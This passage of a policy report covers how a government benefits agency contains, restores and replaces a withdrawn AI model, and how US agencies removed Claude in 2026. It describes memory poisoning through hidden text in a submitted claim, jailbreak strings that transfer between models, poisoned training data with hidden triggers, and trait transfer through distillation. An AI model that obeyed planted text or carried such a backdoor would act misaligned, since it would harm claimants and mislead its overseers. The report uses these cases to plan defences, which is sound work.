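The agency then has to copy its logs of prompts, answers and tool use somewhere the attacker can't reach, and ask the cloud host and integrator to stop deleting theirs. It should ask within hours, because suppliers often keep these logs for only a few weeks. Saving evidence shouldn't delay containment while the attacker is still changing claims. NIST's 2012 edition advised weighing the need for evidence against the possible damage and the need to keep the service available.

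Next, staff should revoke and replace every password and key that the model or its application could read, not just the one they know was stolen. They need to do this from a clean computer, since an intruder still on the old one could copy the new keys.

Stored memory and connected tools need checking before any model comes back. Some AI applications save notes from one session for use in later ones. Suppose an attacker submits a claim with hidden text that leads the model to save a note that payslips from a certain employer need no checks. A new version of the model would read that note and make the same mistake. If nobody knows when the bad notes began, starting with an empty memory is safer. Staff should also compare the rulebook with the text the agency's lawyers approved, and review what each connected tool is allowed to do.

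The agency should restore a model only after that, and it should use a copy it can verify. Model signing lets the agency verify a model if it holds the model's files. The developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The agency recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight since the developer signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025.

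A valid signature proves where a model file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the model was sound at that point. The SolarWinds updates had valid signatures because the attackers had inserted their code before the company signed them, and a developer could likewise sign a poisoned model without knowing it.

An agency that uses a hosted model never holds the model's files, so it has to rely on the host to check them. The agency can save the model's answers to a few hundred fixed questions and compare them with the answers it gets after the restoration. Large differences would suggest that the host is running something else, although this comparison would not reveal a hidden trigger.

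If the developer suspects that training text was poisoned and can't tell when it entered, the agency has no version of the model it can trust. It then needs a model trained on different text. Another company's model may not meet that need if both companies collected the same web pages.

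## Substitution: building systems in which the model can be replaced

If every version of a withdrawn model is suspect, or its supplier has cut the agency off, the agency needs a different model. The choices the agency made when it built the system mostly determine how hard this substitution is.

Replaceability is how long it takes and how much it costs to switch models while maintaining a stated level of quality. The benefits agency might establish, for example, that it can move its claims work to another company's model in two working days, using 30 days of staff time, with no more than 1% of decisions wrong. The definition has to include quality because almost any agency can switch in an hour if it sets no limit on wrong decisions.

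The US State Department replaced Claude quickly but had to accept an older model. Thousands of its staff use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, draft and translate. The President's order against Anthropic came on Friday 27 February 2026, and by the following Tuesday the department was moving StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Staff who had built custom chatbots on Claude had until 6 March to move them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The department had designed StateChat to run on several models, and a source told FedScoop that the order vindicated that choice.

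But GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). The gap hardly matters for translating a letter, but it matters more when a diplomat asks about a government that took office in 2025, unless the chatbot also gives the model recent documents. The department doesn't appear to have published any comparison of the two models on its own work, so it isn't known whether GPT-4.1 does that work as well as Claude did.

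### What a replaceable system needs

A gateway lets an agency change models in one place. If 40 applications reach their model through a gateway, staff can redirect all of them with one setting. Without a gateway, someone has to change, test and release all 40 applications, some of which probably belong to different contractors.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, a shared gateway for federal agencies. According to FedTech (2025), USAi offers a chatbot, a connection for agencies' own software, and a console that combines access control with model evaluation. GSA's chief information officer, Dave Shive, described it to FedScoop as a "model garden" from which staff can choose, since models have different strengths. GSA's own applications can use the connection for tasks such as drafting procurement documents. GSA can remove one company's model from USAi while the rest of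 the platform keeps running.

The gateway also needs a common request format, an agreed way for programs to write a question and its settings and to read the reply. USAi uses the format OpenAI introduced, which has become an industry standard. Without a common format, a new model may reject the requests the gateway sends it.

Even with a common format, models differ in how much input they can accept. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models whose maximum input ranges from 128,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A long benefits file that fits into the old model may not fit into its substitute, and then the application has to split or shorten it.

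Prompts and tool descriptions should be in separate files outside the application. A prompt contains the written instructions that the application sends to the model with each claim. The model also receives tool descriptions, which state what each tool does, such as looking up past payments, and what information it needs. If prompts and descriptions are in the program's code, changing one sentence takes a new software release, and the agency may have to wait for the integrator to make it. With separate files, staff can keep a tested set for each model and switch sets within minutes.

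To tell whether a substitute reaches the stated quality, the agency needs its own test set of past claims for which experienced caseworkers have agreed on the correct outcomes. At the usual 20 decisions a day, one caseworker needs 50 days to prepare 1,000 test claims, so the agency can't leave this until the day of a withdrawal. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set, built from core tasks and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the supplier, model version, prompts or document collection changes. USAi lets staff compare several models' replies to the same prompt, which helps them choose candidates but can't replace a test on 1,000 claims.

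The agency should keep its own logs in a plain format. Each entry should record the request, the documents used, the exact model version, the reply and the caseworker's final decision. These records are the best material for testing a substitute, and if they exist only in the old supplier's account, the agency may lose them along with the model.

The substitute shouldn't automatically receive these logs as its own memory. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes experiments in which one model took over another's work history partway through a task. The new model's behaviour shifted towards the old one's in several tasks, although the experiments don't establish how much this affected performance. Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history, which would be useful if an agency had to replace a model because of a contract dispute. But an agency that withdrew a model for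 misbehaviour should keep that model's notes as evidence and start the substitute without them.

Switching models can also harm conversations already in progress. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested nine models in every combination, replacing the model for the last turn of a conversation. On one test, switching raised or lowered scores by up to about four points, but switching between versions of GPT-5 hardly changed them. The benefits agency can avoid the problem by restarting unfinished claims from the original documents.

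Finally, the agency can keep a second model running on a share of the work. At 5%, it would handle 300 of the 6,000 daily claims, or about 6,000 a month, which is enough for caseworkers to learn its typical mistakes. If the substitute does no real work until an emergency, staff may discover only then that an access key has expired or that nobody connected the payments database. The agency still has to arrange spare capacity, because taking over all the claims would increase the second model's workload twentyfold, and the supplier may limit how many requests it accepts.

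A cautious agency can start by having both models draft the same claims and using only the first model's drafts. Staff can then compare the two directly at no risk to claimants, but the agency pays for two drafts of each claim.

### The case for several models

The argument for keeping several models depends on three claims: one supplier is a single point of failure, models can do each other's work, and their faults are independent.

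The events of 2026 support the claim about suppliers. "No single AI vendor is too big to fail," analysts at the advisory firm Gartner wrote in February, as quoted in FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s Claude*. But an agency that buys from two developers can still lose both models to one outage or dispute if they run on the same company's cloud or come through the same integrator. The agency should therefore check every company involved in delivering its second model.

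The other two claims are much less certain.

### Can one model do another's work?

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a model replacement at Verint, which makes call-centre software. Verint's question-answering service handled 5.3 million chats a month on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Eleven candidates had passed the company's checks on cost, privacy and licensing.

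Verint ruled out two of the models, both from OpenAI, because they couldn't consistently produce the format its software required. It rejected three more because it couldn't be confident that they answered better than the old model, and another because it was slow. It chose one of the remaining five for most of the work and another for requests that included files. It expected at least the same quality as before at a lower price.

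Good substitutes existed, but fewer than half of the plausible candidates qualified. Verint also had advance notice of the retirement. An agency that picks a substitute by reputation on the day of a withdrawal could easily pick one of the six that did not qualify.

#### Moving the prompts

Verint's old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. Casey and colleagues tried five rewritten versions on one substitute, and none was clearly better than the original on both test sets. But *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prompt written for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt written for the second, and calls the problem "common and severe".

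Other measurements suggest that reusing an old prompt causes a modest average loss. Venkataraman and colleagues at Amazon tested how well models extracted details such as colour and size from 128,000 product records. They scored models on F1, which combines the share of details a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. On text alone, adapting the old prompt to the new model raised F1 by only 0.5 to 1.5 points over reusing it word for word. The instructions about the task carried over reliably, and most of the adaptation concerned output formats and each supplier's conventions.

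*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned prompts for each of eleven models and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, but nearly one answer in ten differed from the one the model gave with its own prompt.

Occasionally a prompt that works on one model fails completely on another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested shortened prompts on six models. Most worked on models other than the one they came from, but one prompt failed on all five of the other models. A claims agency could probably tolerate losing a point of accuracy for a week, but a complete failure would leave it with no substitute. It should therefore test its prompts on the second model before it needs to switch.

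Adapting prompts in advance also saves time. Venkataraman and colleagues estimated that adapting them by hand takes about 60 person-days per model. Their automated method needed two days of staff time and finished in one to six days, depending on the model.

#### Answers that get worse

A regression is a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for regressions in upgrades between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions on specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a right answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

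In each subject, all three upgrades made answers to some questions reliably better and answers to others reliably worse. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, answers to between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions still got reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose question sets that were neither trivial nor impossible for these models, so the rate could be lower on routine claims.

Some of the damage was only to the format. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when small formatting differences were allowed. A caseworker would hardly notice such differences in a reply, but a program that needs the word "refuse" in a particular field might reject the whole draft.

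Smaller models show a similar pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two generations of Meta's Llama model 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer model scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. In a pair of Qwen models, the newer one also scored higher overall but did worse on law, which would be a problem for an agency that applies legal rules and expected an improvement.

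Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether software could spot likely regressions in real time and send the affected requests back to the old model. Sending back a tenth of requests clearly improved accuracy in only one of three examples. An agency that has withdrawn its old model can't send requests back to it anyway.

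These studies all compare successive model versions from the same developer. Switching developers probably changes more answers, since the models have less training in common, but careful question-by-question measurements of such switches are scarce. Several models can often do the same job about equally well, but replacing one with another will change the results for some of the people affected.

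### Two models with the same score

Suppose the benefits agency gives its old model and a possible substitute the same 1,000 test claims, and both get 95% right. The test set has a larger share of hard claims than the daily work, so these scores are lower than the 99% the agency expects on ordinary claims.

Each model has made 50 mistakes. If they are the same 50, no outcome changes when the agency switches. If the two sets of mistakes don't overlap at all, 50 claims that used to come out right will come out wrong, and 50 others will improve. In general, if both models are wrong on $s$ claims, the number of outcomes that change between award and refusal is

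$$2(50 - s)$$

which can be anything from 0 to 100. Accuracy is the same in every case because the gains and losses cancel out.

If the old model and its replacement each get 1% of 6,000 claims a day wrong on ordinary work, up to 60 people a day could receive a wrong decision where the old model would have been right. The real number is probably lower. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, found that equally good models may disagree much less than the worst case allows.

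The losses may also fall mostly on one group. If 80 of the test claims come from self-employed people and 40 of the substitute's 50 mistakes are among them, the substitute gets half of the self-employed claims wrong even though it is 95% accurate overall.

#### An acceptance test

To find these changes, the agency has to compare the two models claim by claim. Suppose ten claims are wrong under both:

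| | Substitute right | Substitute wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 910 claims | 40 claims |
| **Old model wrong** | 40 claims | 10 claims |

Staff should read the 40 claims in the top right corner first, because these are the regressions. Forty unrelated errors may be acceptable, but if all 40 were refusals of self-employed people, the substitute wouldn't be ready for that group.

A model can answer the same claim differently on different days, so some of the 80 changes may be due to chance. The agency can measure this variation by running the old model twice on the same claims. If the two runs differ on 20 claims, a difference of 80 between the old and new models is clearly more than chance. The old model may be unavailable after a withdrawal, so the agency should store answers from several runs while it is still in service.

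The substitute also needs several test runs on each claim. If it gets a claim right only half the time, one run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, but five runs miss it only about 3% of the time. In Xu and Wu's data, none of the 457 reliable changes would have been statistically detectable from one answer per model. Cacioli found that a single run missed 42% of the real changes in Llama, and about a quarter of the changes it flagged weren't reliable. Running 1,000 claims five times takes 5,000 requests, which is less than the agency's normal daily traffic.

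The agency should set the pass marks before it sees the results. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose separate marks for separate risks. In their example, a model that writes software must pass more than 95% of tests on complex code, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations. They admit that the thresholds in their own trial were intuitive. The benefits agency might require:

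- a readable reply in all 5,000 runs;
- an overall error rate no higher than the old model's;
- no type of claim with more than two extra errors per hundred;
- the right outcome in every run for a short list of claims where a mistake would leave someone without food or housing.

These rules would reject the substitute that fails self-employed people, even though it passes on overall accuracy. But results from only a few claims are weak evidence. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 claims of one type, its true error rate could still be about 3%. The test set should therefore include extra claims from the groups that mistakes would harm most.

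Software can check whether a draft says "award" or "refuse", but a caseworker, rather than another model, has to judge the reasons, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic graders with human judgement, and on questions from Verint's own field even the best one marked about 38% of the wrong answers as correct.

Even an acceptable substitute raises a question of fairness. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses how people refused a loan by one model may reasonably doubt that the refusal was fair if an equally accurate model would have approved them. A claimant refused in the week after a switch could make the same complaint.

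An agency can reduce this unfairness by using both models on difficult claims and sending disagreements to staff. In the example, caseworkers would decide 80 of the 1,000 claims. If they decide all 80 correctly, errors fall from 50 to the ten claims that both models get wrong. The agency gets this benefit only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

### Faults that two models share

Measurements suggest that real models' errors aren't independent. If they were, two models that each got 5% of claims wrong would both be wrong on only two or three claims in 1,000.

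Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

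Models from the same company made more similar errors, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an agency, which will naturally choose two of the best models available.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake, but applying to 20 employers helped them much less than it would have if the employers' decisions had been independent.

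Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which makes these correlations harder to interpret.

Researchers dispute how much of this agreement is the models' fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that "too much" agreement depends on what one expects from independent models. If some questions are hard, good models will tend to fail on the same ones without copying each other. But the cause makes little practical difference to the benefits agency. If a badly scanned tenancy agreement confuses both models, switching won't help that claimant.

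#### Attacks that work on both

An attack developed against one model may also work on its substitute. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for strings of odd characters that made freely available models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose inner workings they couldn't see. A combination of strings succeeded on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but on only about 2% of those to Claude 2. These models are now obsolete, but the gap between the results means an agency can't assume either that an attack will transfer or that it won't.

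If an agency withdraws a model because of a particular attack, it should try the same attack on the substitute before switching. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could write the same exploit as Claude Fable 5, so replacing it with one of them would have achieved little.

#### Common ancestry

Some faults can pass between models through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Filtering couldn't have prevented this, because the numbers contained no references to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which is a good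 reason to choose a substitute with a separate origin.

A model's origin can be hard to establish. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a model from Google and one from the company Writer, yet found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Different company names are therefore weak evidence of different models. The agency can ask suppliers about ancestry and compare wrong answers on its own test set, because a model that makes the same strange mistakes as another is a poor replacement for it.

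How much shared faults matter depends on why the agency is switching. A second model with the same weaknesses is still a good replacement after a supplier dispute or an outage, but it may offer little protection after a dangerous fault or a poisoning attack.

### What it costs

Usage fees for the second model are probably the smallest expense. Each model needs its own prompts and tests, and Casey and colleagues report that Verint has to replace retiring models roughly every 12 months. An agency with two models may therefore face two replacement projects a year. The second model also needs security approval, and a second company may receive claimants' personal data.

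A gateway costs money too. USAi has ended its free trial, and GSA is setting the rates that agencies will pay.

The gateway can become the single point of failure it was meant to remove. If it stops, all 40 applications stop, even if every model is working. It can also send requests to the wrong place. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 incident at Anthropic in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Those errors occurred inside the supplier's own systems, but a wrong setting in an agency's gateway could similarly send benefit refusals to a model the agency had tested only on meeting notes. To catch this, the log should record which model actually answered each request.

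A gateway is also an attractive target for attackers. It may hold the keys to every model and handle every prompt, so an intruder could read claimants' files or quietly redirect them to another model. A connection that bypasses the gateway would keep the most urgent application running during a gateway outage. But it gives staff another route to close when they disable a model, so it should stay off until needed and be listed in the inventory.

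Keeping a second model ready is probably worthwhile for a large service. Suppose it takes the benefits agency 200 staff-days a year, and the agency needs the second model once in ten years. Switching in two working days instead of 15 would then keep 78,000 claims out of the backlog, or 39 for each staff-day of preparation. An agency with 100 such claims a day would keep out only 1,300 for about the same work, or less than one per staff-day.

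The smaller agency can still take the inexpensive steps of keeping its prompts in separate files, saving its logs in a plain format and testing one named alternative on a few hundred claims twice a year. Chris Kraft, the Secret Service's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the difficulty is knowing which AI model suits which use, not finding other models. The twice-yearly tests would give the agency most of that knowledge for its own claims.

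## What happened when US agencies had to remove Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. The order became the largest test so far of whether a government can replace an AI model, though it arose from a dispute over terms of use rather than a fault in the model. Outside the negotiations over those terms, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" on Claude from its government customers, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed.

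FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or another Anthropic tool, a count it called almost certainly too low. Anthropic had offered its services for a dollar a year per agency, and the low price probably made it easy for agencies to adopt Claude without planning how to remove it.

### The dispute and the two rulings

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and told the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth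 gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused, though he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The President posted his order on social media at 3:47 that afternoon. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of potential risks such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon announced that it was "effective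 immediately", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond first, and had gone beyond what one of the two laws allows. The final order explicitly states that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

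On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

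The two courts disagreed about the government's motives and about how much risk justifies such a step. Anthropic has no access to Claude on a classified network, so it couldn't have switched the model off during an operation. But a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, without anyone intervening, so the majority's concern doesn't depend entirely on secret access. The concern is still about what a model might do, and neither ruling relies on a case in which Claude had failed the military.

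### An order without instructions

Agencies couldn't easily tell from the President's post how long they had to stop using Claude. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months. FedScoop reported that agencies in general had six months, and NASA planned for six months.

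Nearly three weeks later, several agencies still had no formal guidance beyond the post, technology officials said in The Hill's *Nobody really knows* (2026). At one civilian agency, leaders told staff to stop using Anthropic's products and promised to get back to them with details. The Kaspersky order of 2017 had at least told agencies what to look for, when to report and when to start removing it. In 2026, each agency had to work out much of this for itself, and the results differed widely:

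| Agency | Use of Claude | Response | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Chats and coding by thousands of staff | Cut access within hours | Lost chats and code |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS | Scientific and regulatory work | Moved staff towards Gemini while Claude stayed on | One employee feared losing 18 months of effort |
| Secret Service | Writing code | Switched to other models | "Easy to change out" |
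| Treasury | Writing code | Switched to other models | Easy, according to a spokesman |
| State Department | Its chatbot, StateChat | Switched within about a week | An older model |
| NASA | One trial chatbot and one planned | Planned for six months | None reported |
| Energy Department | Nuclear risk research and help for scientists | Still reviewing its uses in mid-March | None reported |

#### The health department

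HHS acted fastest, and its staff seem to have lost the most. Its AI leaders received notice of the shutdown less than an hour after the President's post, according to a screenshot seen by The Hill. Thousands of employees then had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. An HHS leader told the newspaper that "people lost their chats" and any code they were working on. Staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini.

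The department had told staff in its first message that it would preserve their user history. Both accounts could be true, because the department could have kept the history without letting staff open it. HHS could have avoided much of this by blocking new requests to the model while letting people read and download their old work. An agency may need to stop a dangerous model within minutes, but that is rarely a reason to lock staff out of their earlier work.

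The shutdown was also incomplete. On the Monday after the order, the department told staff that they could no longer log in to Claude through its main system. But an FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was still available afterward through Elsa, the FDA's own AI platform (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). A notice on an internal FDA website told staff that Gemini would become Elsa's main model and encouraged them to start trying it.

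HHS probably meant to leave FDA reviewers with access to Claude when it closed another route to the model. According to FedScoop, it had told its divisions to identify their dependencies and possible alternatives, but not to change their systems yet. Because the model posed no danger, it made sense to let the reviewers try Gemini before they lost Claude. But if someone had compromised Claude, the same approach would have left the reviewers with access to a compromised model.

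#### Why some switches were easy

The Secret Service used an application that already offered a list of models, so it could choose another, according to FedScoop. State and GSA also had platforms built for several models, and GSA removed Claude from its USAi gateway within hours.

The type of work probably also affected how hard Claude was to replace. Treasury and the Secret Service used it mainly to write code, and a programmer can often tell within minutes that code doesn't run. The FDA employee used it to analyse long scientific studies, where a missed problem may not surface for months. The employee called Claude irreplaceable for that work and said the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts for it. A programmer who switches tools can usually keep the code already written, but a reviewer may have to relearn which kinds of question the new model answers badly.

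The agencies that called their switches easy were judging themselves, and they don't appear to have published any tests comparing their work before and after. A spokesman who calls a migration easy may mean only that everyone has a new login, which doesn't show that the work is as good as before.

### The Pentagon's slower removal

The Pentagon had a much harder job because the military used Claude on classified networks, in some cases during a war. In March, a contractor interviewed for a Reuters article carried by Air Force Times expected that recertifying systems that run on Anthropic's products would take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

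On 10 September, 195 days after the order, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The work on Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, had moved "months ago". If the rest moved by the end of September, the whole process would have taken slightly longer than the six months the President had allowed, but much less time than Saunders estimated.

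Michael's figure needs some caution. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum justifying its designation, so he had reasons to present the move as a success. It is also unclear what the 90% is a share of. Suppose an organisation has one large platform with 900 users and 100 small tools with one user each. Once it has moved the platform, it can report that 90% of users have switched, even though all 100 small tools still depend on the old model.

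The figure also changed little over time. The Russian news site BFM.ru had already reported on 26 August, in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products and would finish by the end of September. If 90% was right both times, progress almost stopped for two weeks. Officials may just have repeated a round number, but the last systems in a removal are often the hardest, because organisations tend to start with the easy ones.

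Even with these doubts, Saunders' estimate looks too pessimistic for most of the Pentagon's uses, though it may well be right for an entirely new system. Replacing the model inside a platform that the military has already approved should need less work, and the Pentagon hurried this migration. This doesn't mean an ordinary agency could do the same without a presidential order.

### What took the time

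#### Security approval

The security reviews for classified networks were a particular problem because, until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance as a company.

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban, but moving to new models took longer. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to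 Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil until 31 August.

Michael later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. His admission is probably credible, since he has an interest in praising the migration. If the Pentagon had approved a second model before February, it could have avoided much of the spring's work.

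#### Prompts and workflows

Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Swapping the model may take only minutes, but people had tailored much of the surrounding software to Claude's behavior.

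Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had built to search through large amounts of data. The developer who writes such an agent knows things about it that may not be documented, such as why a prompt repeats one instruction three times. If that developer has left, the next one has to find the reason by changing the prompt and seeing what breaks.

Code that Claude wrote keeps running after the model is removed. If an agency removes the model over a contract dispute, it can leave that code in place. If the model had been compromised, someone would have to review the code for hidden flaws, and an agency that hadn't recorded which code the model wrote might have to review all of its code.

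#### Users' habits

Users also had to learn the new model's weaknesses, and Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, worried that they would trust it too much at first. Scientific American suggests that heavy users who had built their own workflows would be most affected. They are also the people an agency most needs to test a replacement, because they can recognize a good answer.

#### Reluctance to comply

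Some delay was intentional. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach a deal before the six months ended. Others complied because, as one official said, nobody wanted to end their career over this.

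The delay wasn't unreasonable from these people's point of view. They thought Claude was the best tool they had, and they had heard no evidence that it was dangerous. The legal position was also confusing. The California court blocked key measures early in its case, while the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation. The California judge's final ruling came exactly six months after the President's order and struck down the measures that several agencies had taken, so an agency that had waited until then might have avoided the work of removing Claude.

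The same habit would be dangerous in an emergency. Clear evidence of a fault would probably persuade many staff to act faster than they did in March. But staff who removed a model under an order that a court later found unlawful may suspect that the next order is political too, and delay a day or two while they find out. An order that included the evidence, or at least named an independent official who had checked it, would be easier to trust.

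### What contractors had to report

The Pentagon also ordered its contractors, including major defence companies, to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products and to begin phasing them out, according to Air Force Times. The results don't appear to be public, so it isn't known how many hidden uses the reports uncovered.

Contractors first had to work out what counted as relying on Claude. A company might sell the military a product that calls Claude, use Claude to write software for the military, or use it only to answer emails from unrelated customers. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" covered all of these. Anthropic argued that his designation affected only the use of Claude on Defense Department contracts, and the California court struck down the wider ban. Civilian officials told The Hill that they didn't know whether the President's order covered contractors who used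 Claude in their own work but not directly for an agency.

What an agency asks its contractors about a faulty model should depend on the fault. If the model gives wrong answers, the agency needs to know about products that call it and work the contractor has already delivered with its help. If someone has tampered with the model, the agency also needs to know about software it wrote. A contractor that uses the model for unrelated customers may have a problem of its own, but the agency gains little by forbidding that use. Contractors can also answer a narrow question faster, which matters if the agency needs replies the same day.

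Removal costs money even when the contractor agrees. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told The Hill that replacing a subcontractor that uses Claude carries a cost nobody could have foreseen when they bid. Contractors also had to guess whether the ban would last. Some were deciding between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

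### Did the work get worse?

Some work became slower. One Pentagon official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do tasks by hand that Claude had done, like searching large datasets. Another senior official said that developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, but that they shouldn't have been relying on a single tool.

It is much harder to tell whether the replacements are worse. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. In September, Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. These people may all be right, because they were talking about different versions, half a year apart, and probably about different tasks. Most complaints about the replacements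 came from anonymous staff who liked Claude, and most of the praise came from an official who had helped remove it.

Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official mainly blamed the GenAI.mil platform rather than the models on it. Users couldn't build agents there, connect their own software or use the tool in their inbox, and restoring Claude would not have changed that.

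For months the Pentagon had both the old model and possible replacements, so staff could have run the same tasks through each and compared the results. An agency that withdraws a model in an emergency can rarely do this, because the old model is already off. No agency appears to have published such a comparison, or even an agreed measure such as errors per hundred reports. The government therefore knows roughly how long the largest replacement of an AI model took, but not how well the new models do the old one's work.

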